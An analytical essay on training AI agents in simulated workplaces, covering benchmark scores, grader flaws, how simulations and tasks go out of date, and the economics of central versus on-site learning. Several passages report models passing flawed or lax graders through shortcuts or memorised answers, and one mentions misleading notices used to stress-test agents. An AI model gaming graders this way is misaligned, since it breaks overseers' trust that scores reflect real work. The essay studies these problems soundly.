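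Scores on APEX-Agents have risen fastest. Vidgen and colleagues reported a best score of 24.0% in January 2026, and Mercor later announced 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest score on Mercor's leaderboard is now 82.4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, with a margin of error of about four points. The test has changed, though. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 tasks, half the original number, and the company released a revised version in September. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that scores from different set-ups aren't directly comparable, because the set-ups differ in which tools they supply and how long they let the model reason.

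Scores differ even among these three professions, though all of them work with documents and spreadsheets. Before Gemini 4 Argon, the best score on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* was 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in investment banking.

In all three benchmarks, the model gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores wouldn't mean models could do these jobs from start to finish. They expect a change like the one in programming, where people spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

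### What is hard to simulate

The Remote Labor Index shows some of the work that simulations leave out. Mazeika and colleagues started with all 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and excluded 18 before they collected anything. They left out work that needs a team, such as project management, or contact with clients, such as coaching. They also left out physical work, most long-term roles without a defined end, and work whose results take time to appear. These kinds of work make up a large part of most people's jobs. Other exclusions had nothing to do with simulation. For example, they dropped several kinds of writing because models could already do much of it, which makes the benchmark harder than freelance work as a whole.

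Agents struggle with unstated requirements even in a simple simulation. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, the company's simulated calendar, which has more than 25 tools, several users and rules about who may see or change what. In one scenario, an agent has to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar, but Bob has several calendars, with names such as "bob-development" and "bob-personal". Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request contained the exact identifier, but only 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

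Agents that failed often took the first calendar that seemed to match, or made up an identifier. Turing also sorted 500 failed tool calls from the simulation. In 51% of them, the agent had chosen the right tool but filled in the details wrongly, for instance by asking for the role "admin" where the software only accepts "owner". In 23%, it had chosen the wrong tool.

The difference grows quickly over a day's work. If an agent received five such requests in a row and each succeeded or failed independently, it would get all five right 56% of the time with exact identifiers and about 1% of the time with descriptions. Turing doesn't name the models it tested, and it sells environments that are meant to fix such weaknesses. Its figures date from February 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since advertised that model as able to organise a user's calendar, but reports no result on this test.

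More practice should help with these lookups. The revised APEX-Agents includes similar tasks, in which the model has to find missing details in messy communications. Mercor (2026) found that a model would sometimes locate the details in one attempt and not look for them in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Gemini models searched the communications most often, but Claude models were generally better at using what they found to answer correctly.

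Other requirements are missing from the records because nobody has put them into words. A simulation can contain a hidden requirement only if its author thought of it, since the grader has to check for it. The person who wrote the task had to know about Dana's five extra days of holiday to hide them from the model. But at a real firm, the owner may discover that he hates a certain phrase only when he reads it in a letter to a customer.

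Colleagues who change their minds are hard to simulate for much the same reason. Builders can already simulate people to some extent. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a benchmark of 516 support tasks, in fields such as car insurance and hotel bookings, where a second model plays the customer and reveals private information during the conversation. A builder can also instruct a simulated manager to change Dana's leaving date halfway through the task, but that change is chosen in advance and has a correct response. A real manager may change her mind because of the draft she has just read, and she may be wrong to do so. A model playing her could improvise, but the grader would then need a way to score whatever followed.

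Another difficulty is that the benchmark's grader passes an attempt only if the final records match a reference copy exactly, so an agent that makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard way fails. Training on such a grader would teach the model that office's data-entry rules along with the judgement, and the next office may have different rules.

Some results take months to appear. Suppose Cirrus Sleep asks a model whether to raise the price of its best pillow. A simulation can jump ahead six months and report the sales, but it has to calculate them from a formula that somebody wrote. If a 10% increase loses 5% of customers in that formula, the model learns to raise prices by 10%, though real customers may respond differently. Real sales would show how they respond, but the firm can't go back and try the old price on the same customers. A simulation's most useful feature is that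 the model can start again from the same point, but this depends on the builders already knowing how the world responds.

A lot of work also has no reliable grader. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each project and found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The Center for AI Safety later built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. Its developers tuned it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched that of human judges, then tried it on two newer ones:

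| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. If a laboratory used this judge for training, most of the work it rewarded would be bad. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order. Reinforcement learning compares attempts, so an overly generous grader could still be useful if it also ranked several attempts by one model correctly. The Center for AI Safety didn't test that.

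Simulated offices can't cover most physical work, which makes up much of the O*NET catalogue. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve a computer, and *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* uses a narrower selection of 2,131. Out of that paper's total of 18,796 tasks, the two counts are 31% and 11%. These shares don't account for how many people do each task or for how long, so they aren't shares of working time. Physics simulators can train robots for some physical tasks, but a copy of a payroll program doesn't help train them to load a lorry.

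### Letting models build the simulations

One reply is that people won't have to build the environments. Models can already write software, invent documents and propose marking schemes, so a lab could have them generate simulations for the whole long tail of tasks. *Agent World Model* spent about 57 cents in model fees on each environment. At that price, one environment for each of a million kinds of task would cost $570,000.

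At least some generated environments teach models something useful. DeepSeek's did, and so did those from *Agent World Model*, many of which contained bugs. A model can apparently learn from flawed environments, as long as the graders are right often enough.

The evidence on realism is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks contained only simplified fragments of real work. Tasks written by people, such as those in GDPval, more often combined several fields and skills, and the researchers still regard human-written tasks as the gold standard. But their data is from early 2026 at the latest, and better models should be able to write more complicated tasks.

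Generated graders are harder to get right, because a model that can't tell good work from bad can't grade it reliably. In the drawing exercise, for example, a model earned points for bicycle-like shapes instead of a pelican. The developers added a second model to judge the pictures, but its scores contained too little useful information for the first model to improve, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In another project, attempts scored zero when a program failed to display the painting in time, so the training algorithm treated a technical fault as a bad painting. The developer fixed this by excluding those attempts. Such faults are easy to correct once someone notices them, but a laboratory with a million generated environments would need software to find most of them.

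This limitation matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with travel plans and code, because a model can then set itself problems it can't yet solve. Generation should therefore work best in subjects that already have plenty of environments, and worst in management or design.

Even a perfect task generator would need data on which tasks occur in real jobs and how often. A model can invent a thousand hauliers with special arrangements, but it can't determine how common such arrangements are, or which unusual tasks a hospital clerk handles in a week, unless somebody has written that down. Laboratories can find out by watching where released models fail, as DeepSeek does when it turns its employees' failed requests into training tasks. This adds real examples of rare tasks to the simulation, but only after a model has encountered them at work.

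## How simulated workplaces go out of date

Even a simulation that covers a job thoroughly stays accurate only for a while, because the real workplace keeps changing after the builders finish. Suppose that Cirrus Sleep were a real firm, and that a laboratory's copy of its office was accurate in January. By the following January, the copy could be out of date in four ways:

- The software changes. The payroll vendor moves the leave balance to another screen, or renames the command that an agent uses to fetch it.
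- The rules change. Cirrus Sleep now lets people carry over three days of holiday instead of five, so the right answer to Dana's task is $3,360 (14 days at $240). The grader still wants $3,840.
- The job changes, partly because AI takes over some of it. Agents now work out most people's final pay, and the clerk only wants a list of doubtful cases. A simulation in which she emails every request would still teach the arithmetic, but not how the office now divides the work.
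- The tasks wear out. Nothing at the firm has changed, but the model now solves Dana's task on every attempt and so learns nothing from it. Or somebody published the task, and the model remembers the answer.

A simulated workplace becomes less accurate as software, rules and jobs change in the real one. A task can also stop being useful for training once the model has learned to do it, even if the task still matches the workplace perfectly. This happens sooner when the model improves quickly.

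### How fast a copy could decay

A simple model gives a sense of the speed, though its numbers are an illustration and not a measurement. Say that Dana's task depends on ten components, such as the leave screen, the email program and the rule on carrying days over. Each has a 2% chance every month of changing in a way that breaks the task, independently of the others. The task is still accurate after a year only if all ten components survive all twelve months:

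0.98^(10 × 12) = 0.98^120 = about 0.09

The chance that a simulated task is still accurate is 82% after one month, 30% after six months and 9% after a year. In an office with 500 such tasks, an average of 455 would be inaccurate after a year.

An outdated simulation of an office can still be worth repairing, because its tasks share most of their components. If all 500 tasks depend on the same ten components, only about two of those will change in an average year, and fixing them would repair most of the tasks. Somebody has to find out which two changed, and the cost of a simulation includes this upkeep.

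### What an old copy still teaches

An inaccurate task can still teach a useful skill. A model that learned to compare Dana's leave balance with her old emails can still do so after the balance moves to another screen, as long as it looks for the balance and doesn't just click where the balance used to be.

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, tested this with an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop. They built each in six versions, most of them modelled on a different era of web design, and kept the content and the tasks the same. The early versions have features such as a search box at the bottom of the page, while the fifth has pop-up advertisements. People succeeded at 97.1% of the tasks in every version. Ishmam and Marino then trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a stronger agent's successful attempts:

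| Versions in training | Score on version 1 | Version 3 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.4% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 16.5% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

On version 5, the model trained on version 1 did about half as well as the untrained one, so training on an outdated copy can be worse than not training. But versions 1 and 5 differ much more than a payroll program and its next update. On version 2, the closest in age to version 1, the model trained on version 1 did slightly better than the untrained one.

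The model trained on five versions did almost as well on the sixth, which it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised the five layouts. It also had about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that scores rose steadily with the number of examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

Agents that operate a screen can fail when an app's appearance or content changes. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on 15 easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in several versions of simple apps. Depending on the version, the average score of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's success at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%. These models are old now, and some of the changes were harsher than any normal update. The harsher changes included German text and notices meant to mislead the agent,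 which lowered Kimi-VL's score the most.

An agent's design also affects how well it copes with change. *RealGUINoise* (2026) disturbed the appearance of interfaces and found that Anthropic's Claude Computer Use lost 6.6% of its performance, while another agent, Browser-Use, lost 41.4%. Agents that click at a position on the screen lost relatively little. In *TimeWarp*, however, models performed more consistently across versions when they read a page's underlying text than when they saw a screenshot, so it isn't yet clear which kind of agent copes best.

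### Code for the wrong version

Programmers rely on libraries, packages of ready-made functions that they call by name, and these change constantly. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tracked 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Depending on the library, its developers had added, removed or altered between 33% and 71% of the functions over those versions. The researchers then tested whether models knew which functions to call and what information each one needs:

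| Model | Functions that stayed the same | Functions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% |

Telling the models which version they were writing for made no measurable difference. They had learned from a mix of code for many versions, and they mostly defaulted to functions that exist in nearly all of them.

The models had to answer from memory, without tools, whereas a coding agent at work can run its program, see the error and look up the function. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks up only what it notices it doesn't know, and an old habit may produce code that runs without error. Letting three of the models reason at length raised their scores but didn't eliminate the gap.

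A model can also be trained for newer software than its workplace uses. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) ran the same 316 programming tasks with older and newer versions of the libraries. Kimi-K2.5 solved 41.4% with the newer versions and 31.5% with the older ones. In another of their tests, a model wrote "base_url" where the installed library required "baseurl", and the program crashed. Cipollone and colleagues found that many public projects use libraries well behind the latest release. If Cirrus Sleep upgrades its payroll program every four years, a laboratory that keeps its own copy current will often train the model on a newer version than the company uses.

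### Websites that changed under the tests

Benchmarks that run on live websites need regular repairs. WebVoyager, one of the best known, has 643 tasks on 15 sites. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of them as too outdated to fix and changed the dates in others, such as booking a flight for a day that had already passed.

It's hard to say how much of the benchmark has aged. The list of 55 came from the makers of Browser-Use, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that many of those tasks were merely difficult. Skyvern, another maker of web agents, rewrote tasks to be easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars instead of five. *Back to Basics* (2026) dropped 107 tasks, but only 16 because their wording was outdated. Most of the others were dropped because no agent could complete them from the researchers' network.

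Graders go out of date as well. In a set of 100 live-site tasks, *WebFovea* (2026) found 13 where the reference answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, and another 16 where the researchers couldn't reach the site. For training, the 13 would be the more serious problem. If a site is unreachable, every attempt fails and the weights don't change. But if the reference answer is last year's figure, a model that repeats that figure from its pretraining data scores higher than one that reads the current page, and the next update reinforces answering from memory. The same would happen if a grader still used Cirrus Sleep's old rule on holiday.

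Test builders have found ways to limit the damage from website changes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) judges only the information an agent finds, not the route it took, so a new menu doesn't break the grader. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

Tasks can go out of date even when the software and everything else around them stay the same. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems based on faults that programmers reported and fixed on GitHub, each with the code as it was before the fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is ageing.

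Faulty tests are the reason that has nothing to do with ageing. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. These faults had been there since the beginning and affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set.

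The other reason is that models had been trained on the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden test required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly when the developers had added it.

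Faulty tests and exposed answers make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, a model that finds its own solution fails, while one that remembers the original fix passes. As more models see the answers, these tests increasingly reward memory.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set from Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this to 8 July 2026. Again, the faults came from how the builders made the tasks, with some tests too strict and others so lax that unfinished work could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must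 have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

The rapid rise in scores matters more for training environments. Barber and Denain report a suggestion to drop a task once its success rate reaches around 70%. A laboratory that did this would have dropped much of this set within eight months and needed new tasks, even if every test had been perfect.

A model that remembers an answer during training doesn't learn what the task was meant to teach, even though remembering isn't cheating. If it remembers $3,840, it gets full marks without opening Dana's emails, so the update reinforces skipping the search. Keeping tasks private helps, and most training environments are private, but even private tasks stop being useful for training once the model can solve them.

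### Varying the simulation in advance

A laboratory can prepare a model for change by varying the simulated office each time the model trains in it. *OpenApps* makes this easy for simple software, because it runs on one ordinary processor and a settings file controls each app's appearance and content. Ullrich and colleagues used the variations only for testing, but they suggest training on them too. The *TimeWarp* result with five versions is some evidence that such training would work.

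The same method could work for rules. The builders could pick a different limit on carried-over holiday for each attempt, print it in the staff handbook and have the grader calculate the correct answer from that limit. A model would have to read the handbook to pass reliably, because a memorised answer such as "five days" would usually be wrong. It would then already be in the habit of checking when a real firm changed its rule.

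All of this happens before release, so this remedy best fits the hope of finishing training early. However, builders can vary only what they think to vary. They might change every colour and every limit and still not foresee that most requests to the payroll clerk will soon come from other agents.

### Reading the current manual

A frozen model can also read about a change when it needs to. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries that were newer than the models' training data. An average of 42.55% of a model's programs ran when it got only a short note about the change, compared with 66.36% when it got the full documentation. Asking models to reason and to check their own work added about 11 percentage points.

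These were small or old models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and current ones would probably do much better. But a payroll model could have the same difficulty after a tax change, when its input contains the new rate but it was trained on years of examples with the old one.

The kind of material makes a difference as well. Le-Anh and colleagues gave Kimi-K2.5 either the official documentation or relevant parts of the installed library's source code:

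| Material in the input | Older versions | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Documentation | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Source code | 37.7% | 46.3% |

But a firm rarely has the source code of its payroll program, so for most office work the manual is the best material available.

### Rebuilding the copy

AI can do much of the work of updating a simulation. For *TimeWarp*, people wrote a plan for each training task after looking at only one version of the site. Each plan lists what to find, in order, but not which buttons to click, so it stays valid after a redesign. An agent followed the plans on all six versions and succeeded at 757 of 768 tasks. If Cirrus Sleep's payroll screens changed, an agent could produce new examples the same way, without anyone rewriting the plan.

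AI can help find broken tasks too, though it misses some. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. The two counts differed most for tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass, and training on those tasks teaches a model to stop early.

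Software makers may be better placed than laboratories to keep simulations up to date. A payroll vendor knows about a new screen months before its customers do, so it could release an updated simulation the day the screen launches. It could also make fewer disruptive changes. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) shows that interface design alone can substantially affect how well agents perform, and advises makers to keep layouts stable and publish documentation for agents. But a vendor can maintain only its own product, and it doesn't know Cirrus Sleep's holiday rule or how the office divides its work.

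Repairing a simulation also doesn't improve a model already in use; the laboratory has to train and release a new one. In the earlier illustration, even if the laboratory repaired everything perfectly just before each release, the tasks as the model practised them would match the workplace only 58% of the time on average with a new model every six months, and 91% with a new model every month.

### Environments fed with live data

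Another way to keep a simulated workplace from going out of date is to build it from data that keeps changing. E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* advertises trading tasks built from real market data. The start-up claims that such tasks never become too easy, because a successful strategy makes the market more efficient and stops working. This is plausible for markets, where other traders respond to whatever works, but E.env is selling the environments and gives no results. Payroll has no opponents who adapt, so although new data from a payroll office would bring new names and amounts, a model that had mastered the work would soon succeed at nearly all of it.

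Live data also removes the shared starting point that makes attempts comparable. If one attempt books the last hotel room, the remaining attempts face a different task. Recorded data can be replayed, but it goes out of date like any other copy, and a later model's training data may include what the market did next.

Real websites also limit how much a model can practise. *Back to Basics* ran one attempt at a time on each site and left two minutes between attempts, because more requests led to more bot checks. That allows at most 720 attempts a day, even if each takes no time. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1's 5.3 million attempts would take 20 years on one site, or about ten weeks spread over 100 sites.

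### Which remedies are learning after release

Reading a new manual is in-context learning, and what the agent learns is normally lost when the session ends. But if an agent fails once because the payroll vendor renamed a command, and then saves a note with the new name, it has learned on the job in the wide sense. It can use the note on the next invoice, while a rebuilt simulation helps only once the next model has been trained and released.

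Retraining a model only in a rebuilt copy of the workplace changes its weights, but this is still practice before the job rather than learning on the job in either sense. The retrained model will then start to fall behind too.

The difference between simulated training and learning on the job is less clear when updates to the simulation depend on what happens at work. Somebody has to notice that the real office has changed, and often the first sign will be a released model making mistakes there. If the laboratory turns those mistakes into training tasks, as DeepSeek does, the next version still practises in a simulation, but it learns from mistakes the previous version made on the job.

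A laboratory can prepare a model for some kinds of change better than others. Varied practice may prepare it for a screen that nobody has designed yet, because finding a button is much the same skill everywhere. But the model can't learn that Cirrus Sleep is cutting the limit from five days to three until the firm has decided to do so. It then has to learn of the change from the handbook, a colleague or a later round of training.

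## What it costs to train once for everyone or to learn in each workplace

Firms pay to teach the same skills over and over. If a payroll clerk earns $60,000 a year and takes two months to learn her job, her employer spends $10,000 on wages before she is fully useful, and the next firm to hire a beginner spends it again. A laboratory only has to teach a skill to a model once, because it can then copy the weights for every customer. The amortisation argument for simulated workplaces is that this spreads the cost of training over every later use.

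Epoch AI points out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy in use needs only a few dozen. The chips that trained the model could therefore run about a thousand copies of it, so it is reasonable to spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

Patel objects that training once for everyone works for common tools but not for skills specific to one company, and he sees no robust, efficient way for AI to learn those yet. His objection depends on how much of a job is the same everywhere and how much it costs to learn the rest on site.

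### A break-even formula

The comparison needs four numbers:

- F is the cost of simulating a job and training a model in the simulation.
- N is the number of workplaces that will use the model for that job.
- c is the cost of learning the whole job in one workplace, with no practice beforehand.
- s is the share of that cost that goes on things common to all the workplaces.

If every workplace teaches its model everything, the total cost is N × c. If a laboratory simulates the common part first, the total is F + N × (1 − s) × c. Simulation is cheaper when

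N > F ÷ (s × c)

At the prices people in the trade report, a faithful copy of one complex product costs $300,000, and each of 500 tasks costs $1,000 to write and $2,400 in computing. That makes F $2.0 million. The other two numbers are assumptions. Let c be $5,000, which would pay for 150 hours of a clerk's time at $30 an hour and $500 of computing, and let s be 0.4. Simulation then breaks even at 1,000 workplaces:

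| Workplaces | Everything learned on site | Common part simulated first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.5 million | $2.3 million | −$1.8 million |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $32 million | $18 million |
| 100,000 | $500 million | $302 million | $198 million |

At 10,000 workplaces, the simulation costs $2 million and saves $20 million in local learning, but another $30 million of local learning remains. That remainder is $3,000 per workplace, and adding more workplaces can't bring the cost of each below that.

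The break-even point is very sensitive to the two assumed numbers:

| Common share of the job | c = $500 | c = $5,000 | c = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 workplaces | 2,000 | 200 |
| 40% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 80% | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

So the better models get at learning on the job, the more customers a simulation needs to break even. Patel claims that a model able to learn at work would make advance training pointless, but here the effect is a matter of degree. If c fell to $50, a $2 million simulation of a job that is 40% common across employers would need 100,000 workplaces. Practice with Excel would probably still pay for itself, but practice with pillow manufacturers' records wouldn't.

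F could also be much lower or higher. Erdil and colleagues priced the computing at what Grok 4's developer charged customers, reasoning that it could have sold them the same computing. A laboratory with idle chips would give up less revenue. If its computing cost a tenth as much, F would be $920,000 and the break-even point would be 460 workplaces. Exclusive rights would raise F. Barber and Denain report that such rights cost four or five times the usual price, which would put the break-even point between 2,200 and 2,600 workplaces.

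### Paying again each year

Simulations go out of date, so F isn't a single payment. The $2,400 computing cost per task covers five uses at $480 each, so each later training run on all 500 tasks costs another $240,000. Suppose the laboratory pays for one such run each year after the first, plus $160,000 for repairs. Over five years, these four renewals bring the simulation's total cost to $3.6 million, and it needs 1,800 workplaces to break even.

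But firms that learn everything on site have to keep up with the same changes. If each would otherwise spend $200 a year relearning the common part of the job, the simulation saves $2,800 per workplace over the five years, and the break-even point drops to about 1,300 workplaces.

A firm that keeps its lessons in customised weights also has to renew them when the base model changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that a fine-tuned model works until OpenAI retires its base model. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI will shut down the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model dated April 2025. A customer who fine-tuned it in April 2026 would get about six months of use. Repeating the training on a newer model wouldn't cost the whole $5,000, but the customer would have to pay for computing and testing again.

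OpenAI is also leaving this business. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI didn't give a reason in its announcement, so it isn't clear whether customers found the service too expensive or stopped needing it.

### A task that only one laboratory has

The biologist who has to tell macrophages from dots that look like them is an extreme case. Nobody else prepares slides exactly as her laboratory does, so N is 1. A simulation would cover the whole task, so s is also 1, and the formula reduces to F < c.

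If she could teach a model the task in ten hours of corrections, and her time costs $60 an hour, then c is $600. A simple copy of her imaging software, at the usual $20,000 for a basic website, would cost 33 times as much before anyone had written a task. N would still be 1 even if an AI company signed up every biologist in the world, because each laboratory has a different problem with its own slides. In the long tail, most tasks have a small N, so simulating them makes sense only if F is tiny.

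### The price of training for one customer

Local learning has its own costs, and computing is one of the smaller ones. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the prices of Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines. A typical job uses about 50 million tokens, or 10,000 to 15,000 examples that the model sees a few times each. HatchWorks gives the August 2026 price charged by Together AI, a competitor. Amazon's cloud business sells a more ambitious service, Nova Forge, which lets a customer mix its own data into the training of an Amazon model from an early stage. It costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025).

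| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Rented chip, 8-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens | about $4.55 |
| Tinker, 8-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens | $22 |
| Together AI, small model, 50 million tokens | $24 |
| Tinker, 397-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens | $330 |
| Amazon Nova Forge | $100,000 a year |

(Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights.) Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips, so the comparison with a rented chip suits his employer. Even at Tinker's prices, though, a small company pays very little. If Cirrus Sleep trained a model on 2,000 of the clerk's emails, at 300 tokens each, and went through them four times, the computing would cost about $1 for the small model and $16 for the large one.

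Reinforcement learning costs more than imitation because the customer also pays for all the attempts the model generates. HatchWorks describes a September 2025 test by TensorZero, a maker of AI software, in which training a model to extract data cost $65.07 with reinforcement learning and 9 cents with imitation. On a customer service task, reinforcement learning made the model worse.

Deciding what the model should learn is the expensive part. Solimano (2026) writes for Applied Compute, which trains custom models for businesses. She reports in *Moats Need Models* that the data customers hand over on the first day is rarely in a form a model can learn from, and that her colleagues have to work out with the customer's experts what counts as good work. A grader that scores work slightly wrong teaches the model the wrong thing, and often nobody notices until the model has learned a shortcut.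 Applied Compute sells help with this problem, so she has reason to stress the difficulty, but people who build simulated workplaces also complain about it.

A firm that trains its own model therefore does much of an environment builder's work for a single customer. Paying an expert $60 an hour to spend 100 hours on the grader would cost $6,000, more than the whole $5,000 in the example. A firm can avoid most of this by having the model take notes on corrections instead.

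### Keeping separate weights for each customer

A provider also has to store each customer's weights, usually as the small additions that low-rank adaptation produces, which are called adapters. An adapter has to be in a chip's memory before the model can use it, and its size depends heavily on how the model is built. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, calculated how many would fit in 100 gigabytes:

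| Model | Size of one adapter | Adapters in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.70 GB | 142 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The adapter needs a separate piece for every expert, and Qwen3 30B-A3B has 128 in each layer, so these models are among the most expensive to keep in memory after training. They are also among the cheapest to customise, because Tinker charges only for the part of the model that is active at any moment.

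Huynh puts the rent for an 80-gigabyte chip at $1.30 an hour. At that rate, 100 gigabytes costs about $14,200 a year, or $30 per customer for Llama3 8B and about $890 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. A customer that needs a whole chip would pay about $11,400 a year, more than twice the $5,000 cost of learning the job in the example. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, a service for customising open models, uses dedicated chips when a customer puts its model into production.

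Providers can keep rarely used adapters in cheaper memory and load them on request, but this causes delays. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight chips. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in the chips' memory, the answer to one request in twenty took hundreds of seconds to begin. They propose moving the adapters to a separate server shared by several copies of the model, and report that this let a system handle about three times as many requests within its time limits.

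Smaller adapters are another solution. Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Scute*, served between 64 and 1,024 customers from one 48-gigabyte chip, using types of adapter that store only a few short lists of numbers for each customer. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a model with built-in lookup tables, in which each user's facts occupy a few rows. The server swaps in a user's rows before answering a request and restores the originals afterwards. In tests, the number of users hardly affected its speed. Such a table could store the promise to pay Tom on arrival. However, the method works only with models that were pretrained with these tables, and the tests handled one request at a time.

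Notes need no separate weights, but the model has to read them again for every task. If an agent at Cirrus Sleep reads 10,000 tokens of notes for each of 100 tasks a day, the reading costs $750 over a year of 250 working days, assuming a price of $3 per million tokens. Providers often charge less for input that a model has recently read. With Tinker's discount of 80%, the reading would cost $150 a year.

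### Lost skills and mistakes at work

Catastrophic forgetting adds to the cost of local training, and SiliconANGLE reports that it becomes more likely as a model is trained on more of a company's own data. Amazon mixes in its own general training data throughout, which AWS claims reduces forgetting significantly compared with training on the customer's data alone. But the customer then pays to train on material the model had already learned, and somebody still has to check that a model trained on Cirrus Sleep's style of email can still handle final pay.

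Mistakes can cost much more. In a simulation, failed attempts cost only computing, and Barber and Denain's interviewees were content with tasks that a model solves once in 64 attempts. A model learning at that rate in a real payroll office would make 63 mistakes for each success. If each mistake cost $50 to fix, each success would cost $3,150. If the clerk instead spent three minutes checking each draft before it went out, the 64 checks would take a little over three hours of her time, worth about $96. The cost of learning at work therefore depends on whether people can catch mistakes cheaply, as they can with draft emails but not with a promise made on the phone.

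A model that has already practised elsewhere makes fewer of these mistakes, but the break-even formula leaves this out because it includes only the savings on the common part of the job. If Barnett and colleagues are right about varied practice, the local part would become cheaper too. If practice halved the remaining $3,000, the saving per workplace would rise from $2,000 to $3,500, and the break-even point would drop to about 570 workplaces. At 10,000 workplaces, local learning would cost $15 million instead of $30 million. The halving is only an assumption, but the experiment with held-out occupations could measure the real figure.

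### Lessons that firms won't share

Firms could in principle save much of this money without simulation. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 workplaces let their models learn the whole job on site, at a cost of $250,000 in total, and that comparing what the 50 models learned is enough to tell the common lessons from the local ones. The provider then copies the common lessons to the other 9,950 workplaces, which each spend $3,000 on learning the rest of the job. The total is $30.1 million, almost $2 million less than with the simulation, and the common lessons would come from real work.

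Many firms won't agree to this. Solimano writes that in nearly every conversation, companies say they are uncomfortable giving a leading AI laboratory their most sensitive data or the records that show how their product works. Some compete with the laboratories that supply their models. Others don't want competitors to benefit from what they have learned, even when it isn't secret. Her company gains from these worries, but they do affect how AI services work. According to Huynh, Thinking Machines promises not to train on its customers' data, and Snowflake advertises that a firm can customise a model inside its own data platform. A firm that trains its model this way protects its secrets, and its competitors have to learn the same lessons themselves.

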